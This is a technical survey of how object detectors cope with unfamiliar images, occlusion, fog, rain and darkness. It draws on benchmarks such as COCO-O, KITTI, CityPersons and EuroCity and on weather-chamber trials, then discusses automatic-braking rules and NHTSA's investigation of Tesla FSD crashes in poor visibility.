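| Detector | COCO mAP | COCO-O weather | COCO-O, all six subsets | Effective robustness |
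|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 25.1 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 24.9 | +4.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.3 | 27.8 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 25.9 | 16.6 | +0.2 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 30.0 | 17.1 | −1.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 30.2 | 18.5 | −1.5 |

Most early detectors improved on unfamiliar images about as much as their COCO scores predicted. Changes to the parts after the backbone had little effect, as Michaelis and colleagues had found with artificial corruptions. Longer training raised the COCO score but did not clearly improve robustness. Mao and colleagues suspect that some of that higher score comes from overfitting to COCO.

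DETR and its successor Deformable DETR fell below the line, and the paper concludes that detection transformers are more vulnerable than older designs. The weather subset gives little support for this. DETR kept 71% of its COCO score on the weather images, as did RetinaNet, while Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 kept 67%. DETR fell behind on drawings, scoring 9.0 on sketches and 12.3 on cartoons, compared with 10.8 and 14.9 for Cascade R-CNN, although DETR was the better detector on ordinary photographs. The weather score is the relevant one for choosing a car's detector, and DETR was about average on it.

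The highest scores on COCO-O came from very large networks trained on far more data, led by EVA, a model with about a billion parameters. Mao and colleagues warn that the training data for such models may have included similar images. If so, bad weather and cartoons were not new conditions for these models, and effective robustness measures how broad their training was. This may not matter to a manufacturer, as long as the detector also works in weather that the training images did not include.

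## Tests of partly hidden objects

A benchmark can label each photograph "fog" or "night" and average the scores for each label, because fog and darkness affect the whole image. Occlusion, however, affects individual objects. If a street scene contains eight pedestrians in plain view and one partly hidden behind a van, the score for that image mostly reflects how well the detector finds the eight.

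Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, trained YOLOv8x, the largest YOLOv8 model, on KITTI and tested it on 709 pedestrians in daylight. By the paper's counts, it missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly hidden ones and 27% of largely hidden ones, or about 9% overall. Largely hidden pedestrians were about a sixth of the total but roughly half of the misses. Distance may explain some of the gap, because the hidden pedestrians were on average farther away (16.9 m against 13.2 m). The paper also does not give the confidence cut-off, and a lower one would reduce all three miss rates.

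Some tests grade occlusion by image. *COCO-OLAC* (2024) sorts COCO pictures into low, middle and high occlusion. *Deep Occlusion-Aware Instance Segmentation with Overlapping BiLayers* (2021) picks out the 1,005 of COCO's 5,000 validation images where objects' boxes overlap by at least 0.2. A model scored only about 3 AP points lower on these images than on the full set. That probably understates the effect of occlusion, because most objects in a crowded picture may still be easy to see. Overlapping boxes are also only a rough sign of occlusion. When a dog lies in front of a sofa, their boxes overlap, but only the sofa is partly hidden.

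### KITTI's difficulty levels

KITTI's annotators labelled each object as fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded or unknown. The benchmark's rules, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, combine this label with the height of the box and with truncation, the share of the object cut off by the edge of the image:

| Level | Minimum height | Most occlusion allowed | Most truncation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
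| Easy | 40 pixels | fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | partly occluded | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | difficult to see | 50% |

These are upper limits, so the hard level also includes every easy object. A "hard" score therefore combines results for hidden objects with results for easier ones, much as the 9% overall miss rate of YOLOv8x obscures the 27%. The moderate level also allows smaller objects than the easy level, so a lower score there could come from size as well as occlusion.

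ViKIENet, which tops KITTI's car leaderboard, scores 98.6 on easy cars, 98.1 on moderate and 93.2 on hard. KITTI ranks detectors by the moderate score, so a team that improves only on largely hidden cars does not move up. KITTI publishes the hard scores only for reference, because people could not recognise about 2% of the objects at that level.

That 2% gives a rough idea of how much information occlusion destroys. Even if all the unrecognisable objects were in the largely hidden sixth, they would make up about 12% of that group. YOLOv8x missed 27% of its largely hidden pedestrians, so a person could probably have recognised more than half of the ones it missed. This estimate is crude because the 2% also covers cars and cyclists.

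### The visible share of the body

Pedestrian benchmarks measure occlusion more finely. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, describe the Caltech collection, filmed from a car in Los Angeles. Annotators drew one box around the visible part of each hidden pedestrian and another around the whole body, estimating where the hidden parts were. The hidden share follows from the two areas:

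hidden share = 1 − (area of visible box / area of full box)

If the full box is 40 × 100 pixels and the visible box is 40 × 45, the pedestrian is 55% hidden.

*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) adds boxes for about 35,000 people to the Cityscapes street scenes. Annotators marked the top of each pedestrian's head and the midpoint between the feet, and software then drew a full-body box whose width was 0.41 of its height. The box around the visible part of the body came from the outlines that Cityscapes already provided. The main test uses "reasonable" pedestrians, who are at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden. The paper defines "occlusion ratio" as the visible area divided by the full area, but its 35% limit refers to the hidden share.

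Zhang and colleagues did not define a "heavy" group for CityPersons. Later papers, including *Mask-Guided Attention Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2019), use pedestrians who are 20 to 65% visible, which matches the heavy range in Caltech. *CrowdHuman* (2018), a collection with about 23 people per image, draws the lines elsewhere:

| Collection | Lightest group | Middle group | Heaviest group |
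|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | none hidden | partial, 1–35% hidden | heavy, 35–80% hidden |
| CityPersons | reasonable, up to 35% hidden | none | heavy, 35–80% hidden |
| CrowdHuman | bare, up to 30% hidden | partial, 30–70% hidden | heavy, over 70% hidden |

A person who is 60% hidden is "heavily" occluded in CityPersons but "partially" occluded in CrowdHuman. *Imagine the Unseen* (2024) applies the CityPersons range to CrowdHuman's pictures, so two papers' results for "heavy occlusion" on CrowdHuman can cover different sets of people.

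The reasonable score, which papers usually quote first, leaves out many pedestrians. According to *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019), only about 56% of the pedestrians in CityPersons' training images are in the reasonable group. People who are more than 80% hidden are in neither group. The height limit also excludes distant people. With Caltech's camera, a person 1.8 m tall is 50 pixels high at about 36 m, so the benchmark's usual test excludes most people farther away.

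Rectangles can also give the wrong figure for how much of an object is hidden. If a lamp post covers the middle of a pedestrian, the box around the visible parts still stretches from one shoulder to the other, so the formula gives 0% hidden.

### The log-average miss rate

Pedestrian benchmarks usually report a log-average miss rate (LAMR) instead of AP. The scorer lowers the detector's confidence cut-off step by step and reads off the miss rate at nine values of false positives per image (FPPI), evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale:

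0.010, 0.018, 0.032, 0.056, 0.100, 0.178, 0.316, 0.562, 1.000

LAMR = exp[(1/9) · Σ ln(mr_i)]

Here mr_i is the miss rate at the i-th value. If no cut-off produces exactly that many false positives, the rules of EuroCity, a later pedestrian dataset, use the miss rate at the nearest lower false-positive rate that the detector reaches. The formula is a geometric mean, so low miss rates pull it down more than they would an ordinary average. A detector with a miss rate of 0.40 at the five strictest points and 0.10 at the other four has an ordinary average of 0.27 and an LAMR of 0.22.

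Dollár and colleagues prefer this measure for detectors used in cars because the number of false alarms a driver will accept does not depend on how many pedestrians are on the street. They found that LAMR is usually close to the miss rate at 0.1 false positives per image. At Caltech's 30 frames a second, that rate would produce three false positives every second, so a braking system would need to check detections further before acting on them.

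When scoring one occlusion group, the benchmark marks everyone outside that group as an "ignore region", where a detection counts as neither correct nor a false positive. Deleting those people from the labels instead would penalise the detector for finding them. The benchmark compares each detection with the full-body box, even when most of the body is hidden.

### How much more often detectors miss hidden pedestrians

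| Detector | Collection | Visible or lightly hidden | Heavily hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x, 2026 | KITTI, plain miss rate | 3% | 27% | 9 |
| SPNet with cascade, 2020 | EuroCity, LAMR | 4.2% | 21.6% | 5.1 |
| Baseline detector, 2020 | CityPersons, LAMR | 11.9% | 47.9% | 4.0 |
| YOLOv3, 2019 | EuroCity, LAMR | 9.7% | 40.1% | 4.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, 2019 | EuroCity, LAMR | 10.1% | 38.1% | 3.8 |
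| Faster R-CNN, 2017 | Caltech, LAMR | 10.3% | 68.3% | 6.6 |

The CityPersons baseline comes from *Mutual-Supervised Feature Modulation Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2020). Results can be compared only within a collection, and YOLOv8x's figure is a plain miss rate, not an LAMR. In every row, though, the detector missed heavily hidden pedestrians about four to nine times as often as the other pedestrians.

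On EuroCity, SPNet's miss rates were roughly half of YOLOv3's, both for hidden pedestrians and for those in the reasonable group. The reduction was 18.5 percentage points for hidden pedestrians and 5.5 for the reasonable group, but SPNet was still about five times as likely to miss a hidden pedestrian. YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN had similar results, which suggests that one-pass detectors are not especially weak at detecting hidden pedestrians.

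Some of the loss comes from the training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on CityPersons before training it on Caltech, its log-average miss rate (LAMR) for heavily hidden Caltech pedestrians fell from 68.3% to 57.7%. For the "reasonable" group, it fell only from 10.3% to 9.2%. The researchers credit the larger number of hidden people in CityPersons. Because the extra training recovered some of the misses, the hidden pedestrians must still have been partly recognisable.

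### How detectors delete correct boxes in crowds

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) is the step that removes overlapping boxes. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the next surviving box.

Suppose two pedestrians each have a full-body box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the one behind is 10 pixels to the right. The boxes together cover 50 columns of pixels and share 30 of them, so their IoU is 0.60. The network locates both people perfectly, with a confidence of 0.90 for the one in front and 0.70 for the one behind. At an IoU threshold of 0.50, NMS keeps the front person's box and deletes the other, so recall falls from 100% to 50%.

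Raising the threshold above 0.60 would keep the box for the pedestrian behind, but it would also keep more duplicates. If the network had output a badly placed second box for the front pedestrian, with an IoU of 0.55, any threshold high enough to keep the pedestrian behind would also keep that duplicate.

*NMS by Representative Region* (2020) avoids this trade-off by predicting a box around the visible part of each person, along with the full-body box, and comparing the visible-part boxes. In the example, only a strip 10 pixels wide of the person behind is visible, and it lies entirely outside the front person's box. The visible-part boxes don't overlap, so the detector keeps both people.

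Non-maximum suppression (NMS) probably explains only a minority of missed pedestrians on ordinary streets. *CrowdHuman* reports that CityPersons averages less than one pair of strongly overlapping people per image. NMS also doesn't normally delete a pedestrian because of a van in front, since it normally compares only boxes of the same class.

YOLOv10, released in 2024, dropped NMS. It is trained with two output branches, one that matches each real object with several boxes and one that matches it with a single box, and only the second runs when the detector is in use. YOLO11 went back to NMS, while YOLO26 can run without it. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) describes medium and large YOLO27 models that also do without it. Without NMS, a detector has no fixed overlap rule that must delete the second pedestrian in the example. The network still has to learn whether two similar boxes represent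 two people or one, and it gets no extra information about the hidden body. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* concludes that removing NMS does not by itself solve severe occlusion, and recommends benchmarks that report scores by occlusion and overlap.

*Tracking the Unseen* (2026) compared small YOLO models on 50 videos from OVIS, a collection with many partly hidden objects. YOLO11n output 3.12 boxes per frame, YOLOv8n 3.06, YOLOv9t 2.91 and YOLOv10n 2.64. The comparison counted boxes without checking whether they were correct. YOLOv10n, the only one of the four designed to run without NMS, may have missed more objects or output fewer duplicates. A better test would run one YOLOv10 or YOLO26 network with and without NMS on CrowdHuman and report recall for pairs of people at each level of overlap.

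### Hidden objects in COCO

COCO's labels cover only the visible part of each object, so nobody can use them to calculate how much of an object is hidden. In *A Tri-Layer Plugin to Improve Occluded Detection*, Zhan, Xie and Zisserman (2022) found partly hidden objects automatically by training a network to predict an object's full outline from its visible part. For example, if an umbrella's predicted outline extends farther behind a person than the person's extends behind the umbrella, the umbrella is probably at the back. A second network estimated distance, and the researchers accepted the pair only if this network also placed the umbrella farther away.

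This produced two test sets from COCO's validation images. Occluded COCO contains 5,550 objects whose visible part is in one piece. Separated COCO contains 3,522 objects, such as a car behind a row of horses, whose visible part is in several pieces. The second set covers the lamp-post case that visible boxes miss.

Zhan and colleagues measured recall with Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object, and with a stronger version called Cascade Mask R-CNN. An object counted as found if a detection had a confidence above 0.3 and its outline had an IoU above 0.75 with the true one:

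| Detector and backbone | Box mAP on all COCO | Recall, Occluded COCO | Recall, Separated COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 46.0 | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-S | 48.5 | 61.1% | 33.7% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, Swin-B | 51.9 | 62.9% | 36.3% |

Even the best of these detectors found little more than a third of the separated objects. Under the strict rule used here, a detector that draws a perfect box around a car but outlines only one of its two visible pieces fails, so a test of boxes alone would probably give higher recall. The paper does not report recall for fully visible objects under the same rule, so the figures don't show how much occlusion lowered recall.

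Stronger detectors did better on hidden objects, but the gains were small. From the first row to the last, mAP rose by 5.9 points, and recall rose by about 4 points on both test sets. Adding an output that also outlines the objects in front of and behind the target raised the Swin-T detector's recall only to 60.5% and 32.9%. The full method, which also corrects the box in a second pass and gives more weight to the target's own features, raised recall to 62.0% and 34.7%, close to that of the much larger Swin-B model.

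### Artificial occluders

In real photographs, partly hidden objects often differ from fully visible ones in size, distance and surroundings. Pasting an object over part of a clear photograph removes these differences, because the same car can be shown at every level of occlusion. OccludedPASCAL3D+, a collection made this way, covers 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of each object and keeps the original picture for comparison. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) used it to test how well networks estimate an object's orientation. The paper's method led at the lightest level of occlusion but fell behind a rival at the heaviest, so the ranking of methods can change with how much of the object is hidden. A detection test that stopped at 40% could likewise lead to the wrong choice of detector for crowded streets.

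An occluder's position matters as well as its size. Dollár and colleagues divided pedestrians into a grid and found that 7 of 126 possible occlusion patterns covered nearly 97% of real occlusions. Cars and street furniture stand on the ground, so they usually hide the feet and leave the head visible. A randomly placed patch often covers the head instead, so a detector's score on such patches may be a poor guide to how well it detects a pedestrian behind a parked car.

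Simulators can measure exactly how much of an object is hidden. Onyenweaku and colleagues rendered 573 CARLA scenes twice, once with the occluding objects and once without, and divided each pedestrian's visible pixels in the first version by those in the second. Of 3,293 pedestrians, 1,493 were less than 80% visible. The team supplied the true bounding boxes, so the experiment did not measure how many of these pedestrians a detector would miss.

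*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested three models as occlusion increased, in cluttered scenes where a robot looks for a named object. Grounding DINO and OWLv2 find objects from a text description, and SAM 3 outlines them. For all three, the share of confident detections that correctly identified the target object fell to nearly zero under heavy occlusion.

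Their confidence scores tended to fall as more of the target was hidden, except for Grounding DINO's. The correlation between confidence and the visible share of the target was 0.45 for OWLv2, 0.25 for SAM 3 and 0.00 for Grounding DINO. A robot using Grounding DINO could therefore reach for the wrong object with no drop in the detector's confidence. But Grounding DINO did badly even when the target was fully visible. Its best box then had an average IoU of only 0.32 with the target, because it tended to draw the box around the whole group of objects.

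### Occlusion at night and in fog

Few tests combine occlusion with bad weather or darkness. The CARLA tests by Vassilev and colleagues varied both, but with a single stop sign. *Robust Onion* (2026) grouped COCO images by how much their bounding boxes overlap and then added noise or pixelation, so it measured how crowded each image was rather than how much of each object was hidden.

EuroCity provides some evidence from real streets. Its site has a second leaderboard, which appears to cover the collection's night images, and these four detectors have scores on both:

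| Detector | First leaderboard, reasonable / occluded | Second leaderboard, reasonable / occluded |
|---|---|---|
| SPNet with cascade | 4.2% / 21.6% | 6.6% / 23.1% |
| SPNet with FPN | 5.5% / 24.6% | 9.0% / 29.2% |
| Pedestrian2 | 5.6% / 26.6% | 7.1% / 24.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 10.1% / 38.1% | 20.1% / 70.1% |

Treating LAMR as an ordinary miss rate gives a rough check on whether darkness and occlusion make each other worse. Faster R-CNN found 90% of reasonable pedestrians on the first leaderboard and 80% on the second, so its second detection rate was 89% of its first. If darkness had the same effect on hidden pedestrians, the share it found would have fallen from 62% to 55%, but it fell to 30%. For the other three detectors, the same calculation gives a result within 4 points of the actual figure. Darkness and occlusion therefore seem to have made each other much worse only for Faster R-CNN.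 All these results are at least six years old, and the two sets of images show different people and streets.

Better tests are hard to make partly because someone has to estimate how much of each object is hidden in every dark or foggy picture. Onyenweaku and colleagues propose flagging hidden pedestrians automatically by comparing two distance estimates. The first is based on the height of the pedestrian's full-body box, since people are of similar height. The second comes from a depth-estimation network, which finds the nearest surface inside the box. If something is blocking the view of the pedestrian, that surface belongs to the blocking object. For one hidden pedestrian in KITTI, the first estimate was 20.8 m and the second was 13.6 m.

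Given annotators' boxes around one visible and one heavily hidden pedestrian, this method picked the hidden one 89% of the time. On a recording from the team's own robot, whose camera was less than 20 cm above the ground, it did no better than assuming that the smallest boxes contained the hidden people. It has not been tested at night or in rain, when the depth network could fail along with the detector.

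## Trials of real cameras and cars, and evidence from crashes

Photographs from real roads rarely come with measurements of how thick the fog was or how far away each object stood. Researchers can measure both in a weather chamber, a hall that they fill with fog or rain before filming a target at a known distance. Because the camera films through actual droplets, the images also contain realistic camera noise, which images with fog added by software lack.

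### A car dummy driving away in fog

CARISSMA, a vehicle-safety test centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, has a hall of this kind. For *Performance Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Rothmeier and Huber (2021) used the hall to film a car dummy moving away from a standard automotive camera, five times in clear air and five times in dense fog. The dummy started 1 m from the camera and travelled 50 m at 20 km/h on a driverless platform. The researchers kept 220 frames from each run and drew a box by hand around the dummy in all 2,200 frames.

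They compared two versions each of YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD, another early one-pass detector. All had learned from COCO and had no extra training in fog, so this was a source-only test. At 24 frames a second, the dummy moved about 23 cm per frame, which gives a rough distance for each change in the foggy runs:

| Frame | Approximate distance | Result in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | up to 8 m | The dummy does not fit in the picture, and only Faster R-CNN detects it confidently |
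| 60 | 15 m | SSD's confidence starts to fall |
| 100 | 24 m | The confidence of the other three starts to fall, and YOLOv3's boxes become less exact |
| 120 | 29 m | SSD no longer finds the dummy |
| 150 | 36 m | The researchers begin to find the dummy harder to recognise |
| 190 | 45 m | Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet have almost no confidence left |

SSD stopped detecting the dummy about 7 m before the researchers had any difficulty seeing it. They knew what to look for, which helps, but the image clearly still contained enough information to recognise a car. Domain shift must therefore account for at least these 7 m of SSD's lost range.

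Distance had much less effect on localisation. In clear air, every detector's average IoU stayed above 0.8 for the whole run. In fog, the averages for SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN also stayed above 0.8 for as long as they reported a box. The drone detector of Levy Birkental and colleagues behaved similarly: its confidence scores also fell while its remaining boxes stayed accurate. YOLOv3, by contrast, found the dummy in every frame of one foggy run, but its boxes fitted steadily less well from about 24 m.

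The AP scores, at an IoU threshold of 0.50, differ widely:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, shorter training | 0.999 | 0.807 | 19% |
| RetinaNet, longer training | 0.997 | 0.515 | 48% |
| Faster R-CNN, shorter training | 0.998 | 0.728 | 27% |
| Faster R-CNN, longer training | 0.992 | 0.526 | 47% |
| SSD-512 | 0.983 | 0.361 | 63% |
| SSD-300 | 0.893 | 0.080 | 91% |
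| YOLOv3-416 | 0.996 | 0.181 | 82% |
| YOLOv3-spp | 0.907 | 0.068 | 93% |

YOLOv3's scores are hard to reconcile with the frame-by-frame results. Between frames 30 and 100, nearly a third of each run, it apparently had good confidence and well-placed boxes. Those frames alone should give an AP of about 0.3, unless the detector also produced many confident false alarms or put the dummy in the wrong class. The paper does not explain the difference. One row also contains a misprint, since YOLOv3-416's listed loss of 0.785 fits a clear score of 0.966 but not 0.996.

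RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN did much worse in fog when trained three times as long, although they did just as well in clear air. Rothmeier and Huber suggest that the shorter training left the networks less closely fitted to clear images. Mao and colleagues found that longer training did not clearly improve robustness on COCO-O, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the 1,100 foggy frames are all of one dummy in one hall, and amount to five repetitions of a single scene. They can show that a detector fails in fog, but the ranking of detectors might change with a different car.

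The fog was probably also thinner than the quoted visual range suggests. Rothmeier and Huber say the hall can produce fog with a visual range of 20 m. In uniform fog that thick, only about 0.5% of the contrast would remain at 36 m, so black and white would differ by roughly one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Yet they still saw the dummy clearly at that distance and could often recognise it at 50 m. Visibility during the runs was probably nearer 40 m than 20 m, or the fog was uneven.

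### Fog and rain with measured strength

A larger set of recordings from the same hall, published in 2025, includes those missing measurements. For *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues placed a car, a pedestrian dummy and a calibration ball at ten distances from 5 to 50 m. They used stereo cameras and lidar to record 30 dry sequences in three kinds of light, 50 in rain and 10 in fog.

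For each fog sequence, operators filled the hall with fog until visibility fell to about 8 m, then recorded for about ten minutes as it rose to 100 m. An instrument measured visibility by comparing the laser light it sent out with the light it received back. Contact with the cold floor and walls kept the fog moving, which made the readings fluctuate. Fadl and colleagues therefore recommend averaging them over at least 30 seconds. The rain fell at five rates from 20 to 100 mm per hour, all of them heavy by ordinary weather standards.

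The researchers then ran YOLO11x, the largest YOLO11 model, and DETR on a sample of the images. Both had learned from COCO, and only detections with a confidence above 0.50 counted. The table shows the confidence for the pedestrian dummy. The contrast column follows from the measured visibility, on the assumption that the fog was even:

| Condition | Distance | Contrast left | YOLO11x | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
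| Dry | 50 m | 100% | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Fog, visibility 100 m | 20 m | 55% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 30 m | 10 m | 37% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 10 m | 10 m | 5% | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | not measured | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | not measured | no detection | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | not measured | no detection | 0.87 |

At 10 m in fog, YOLO11x had a surprisingly high confidence of 0.83 with only 5% of the contrast left, perhaps because a person at that distance covers many pixels. The fog between the camera and the dummy may also have been thinner than the fog at the instrument.

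Rain had little effect on detection up to about 30 m and a large effect beyond that. Fadl and colleagues conclude that DETR copes better with heavy rain at long range, perhaps because a transformer can use the whole picture to interpret each part. But DETR was also far more confident than YOLO11x on a dry floor, so the same confidence cut-off of 0.50 is stricter for YOLO11x. At 40 m in 80 mm/h of rain, YOLO11x was only 0.01 above the cut-off. Its "no detection" results could be correct boxes with a confidence of 0.45, and the test does not show how many false alarms a lower cut-off would add. The comparison is still some evidence against the idea that DETR is especially fragile, which was based partly on its collapse in Tran-Le and colleagues' tests with artificial haze.

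Neither study put wet glass in front of the lens. Rothmeier and Huber cite an earlier experiment in which Hasirlioglu and colleagues placed a camera inside a car and tracked the performance of two detectors between sweeps of the wipers. False detections rose in proportion to the number of raindrops on the windscreen. The hall also has no wind or dust. Fadl and colleagues suggest testing headlight reflections and uneven lighting later.

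### Night tests of automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its sensors find an obstacle and the driver has not reacted in time. Safety organisations test it by driving the car towards a dummy and recording whether it stops, or how much speed it loses. This measures braking rather than detection, since radar can make up for a camera that misses the dummy, and the software can brake too late even when the camera finds it. At night, the car's headlights also affect the result.

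The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, introduced a night-time pedestrian test in 2022. The car drives at 12 and 25 mph (about 20 and 40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing its path, and at 25 and 37 mph (40 and 60 km/h) towards a dummy walking along the road. It makes separate runs with low and high beams, on a dry track without fog. Four of the first 23 vehicles tested earned the top rating.

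IIHS also compared real crashes that year. Cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but there was no reduction at night on unlit roads. This is stronger evidence about safety than a track test because it comes from ordinary drivers' crashes. It does not show how much of the night-time failure came from the cameras, because cars also tend to travel faster on unlit roads, which gives the system less time to respond.

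Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme whose standard car dummy Rothmeier and Huber used, added pedestrian tests in darkness in 2018.

Speed matters because braking distance rises with its square. The stopping formula used by Vassilev and colleagues gives a braking distance on a dry road of about 9 m from 40 km/h and 19 m from 60 km/h, not counting any delay in the system. A detector that first recognises a pedestrian at 15 m would therefore be early enough to avoid contact in the 40 km/h test but not in the 60 km/h test. An mAP score for night images would count both detections as equally correct.

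### The US braking rule

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. The standard will make a test of this kind a legal requirement. It requires automatic emergency braking (AEB), pedestrian AEB and a collision warning on all new light vehicles. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* gives the speed range as 6.2 to 90 mph (10 to 145 km/h) for a collision with another vehicle and up to 45.3 mph (73 km/h) for pedestrians. The system has to react at these speeds, but the speeds at which a car must avoid contact altogether are lower.

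The darkness tests allow at most 0.2 lux of surrounding light, about as much as a full moon gives. The car must avoid hitting an adult dummy both when using low beams and when using high beams, at up to 60 km/h if the dummy is crossing, 55 km/h if it is standing still and 65 km/h if it is walking ahead of the car. The standard rules out test runs in rain or fog, so a car could meet every requirement without being tested in either.

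FMVSS 127 also includes a test with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction, but only in daylight. A manufacturer can therefore pass without showing that the car stops for a partly hidden pedestrian at night, the combination in which Faster R-CNN did so badly on EuroCity.

The compliance date for major manufacturers is 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, and moving the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision. In *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown had already described manufacturers as "in limbo" because of litigation and a regulatory freeze.

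Darkness is one of the reasons for the delay. Preliminary government tests of 2025 models found that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's announcement gives no failure rates and does not separate the two conditions, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from failing to see the pedestrian. In the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency doubts whether the fleet can comply in time and warns that some vehicles could become impossible to sell.

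The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension "an unnecessary delay" in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group finds it odd that the government is meanwhile speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a deadline that manufacturers may miss would push them to improve the technology or only keep cars off the market.

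### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

No official track test covers fog, so the best-documented evidence about whole cars in poor visibility comes from crashes. NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. FSD senses the road only with cameras. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

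| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD hits and kills a pedestrian in reduced visibility |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the degradation detection system |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens an investigation of four crashes, covering 2,410,002 vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the investigation, now with nine crashes and 3,203,754 vehicles |
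| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further requests for information |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September |

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) attributes the poor visibility in the original four crashes to conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another involved a reported injury. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an "engineering analysis" (EA26002), the stage at which it examines a suspected defect in depth and may then seek a recall. The number of vehicles under investigation rose partly because 2025 and 2026 models are now included. That number covers cars equipped with FSD, whether or not they are known to have a fault.

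NHTSA set out its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) on the day of the upgrade. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

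These are separate failures. A detector that never reports the car ahead makes the error that a miss rate counts. If FSD found the car and then lost it, the fault may lie in the tracking software, which links detections from one frame to the next. The warning system should work even when detection fails.

A late warning has little value at high speed. A car travelling at 60 mph covers about 27 m in a second. If the alert sounds one second before impact and the driver takes one second to react, the car hits the obstacle without slowing down.

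### Can a car tell when its cameras cannot see?

A detector's own confidence is a poor basis for this warning because, if glare hides a lorry, the detector may output no box, just as it would for an empty road. A car therefore needs a separate check on image quality, such as a network trained to recognise fog, dust and glare.

That network also trades off misses against false alarms. A sensitive setting warns early but may also give false alarms on many drives, and drivers learn to ignore it, while a less sensitive one warns too late in some crashes. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the numbers needed to judge this choice, including correct alarms, false alarms, misses, the cut-off for each software version, and the number of training examples showing fog, glare and dust.

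NHTSA also asks how the warning reaches the driver. It says a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and it wants to know why and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers' ability to respond. Even perfect fog detection would not help much if a driver looking at the road missed a silent yellow message.

NHTSA also asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density for each figure. Public answers would be far more useful than another mAP score because they could be compared with stopping distances. The agency also wants the background to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

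The letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over when visibility gets worse.

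### Tesla's account and the state of the case

Tesla told NHTSA that its updated degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA remains concerned about both the original system and the updated one. In March it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents, which would bring the total to 15 if all proved relevant.

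On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that a technique called "direct photon-counting" keeps glare from degrading camera performance. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results. If the technique uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, it could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover detail from overexposed pixels or restore contrast lost in fog.

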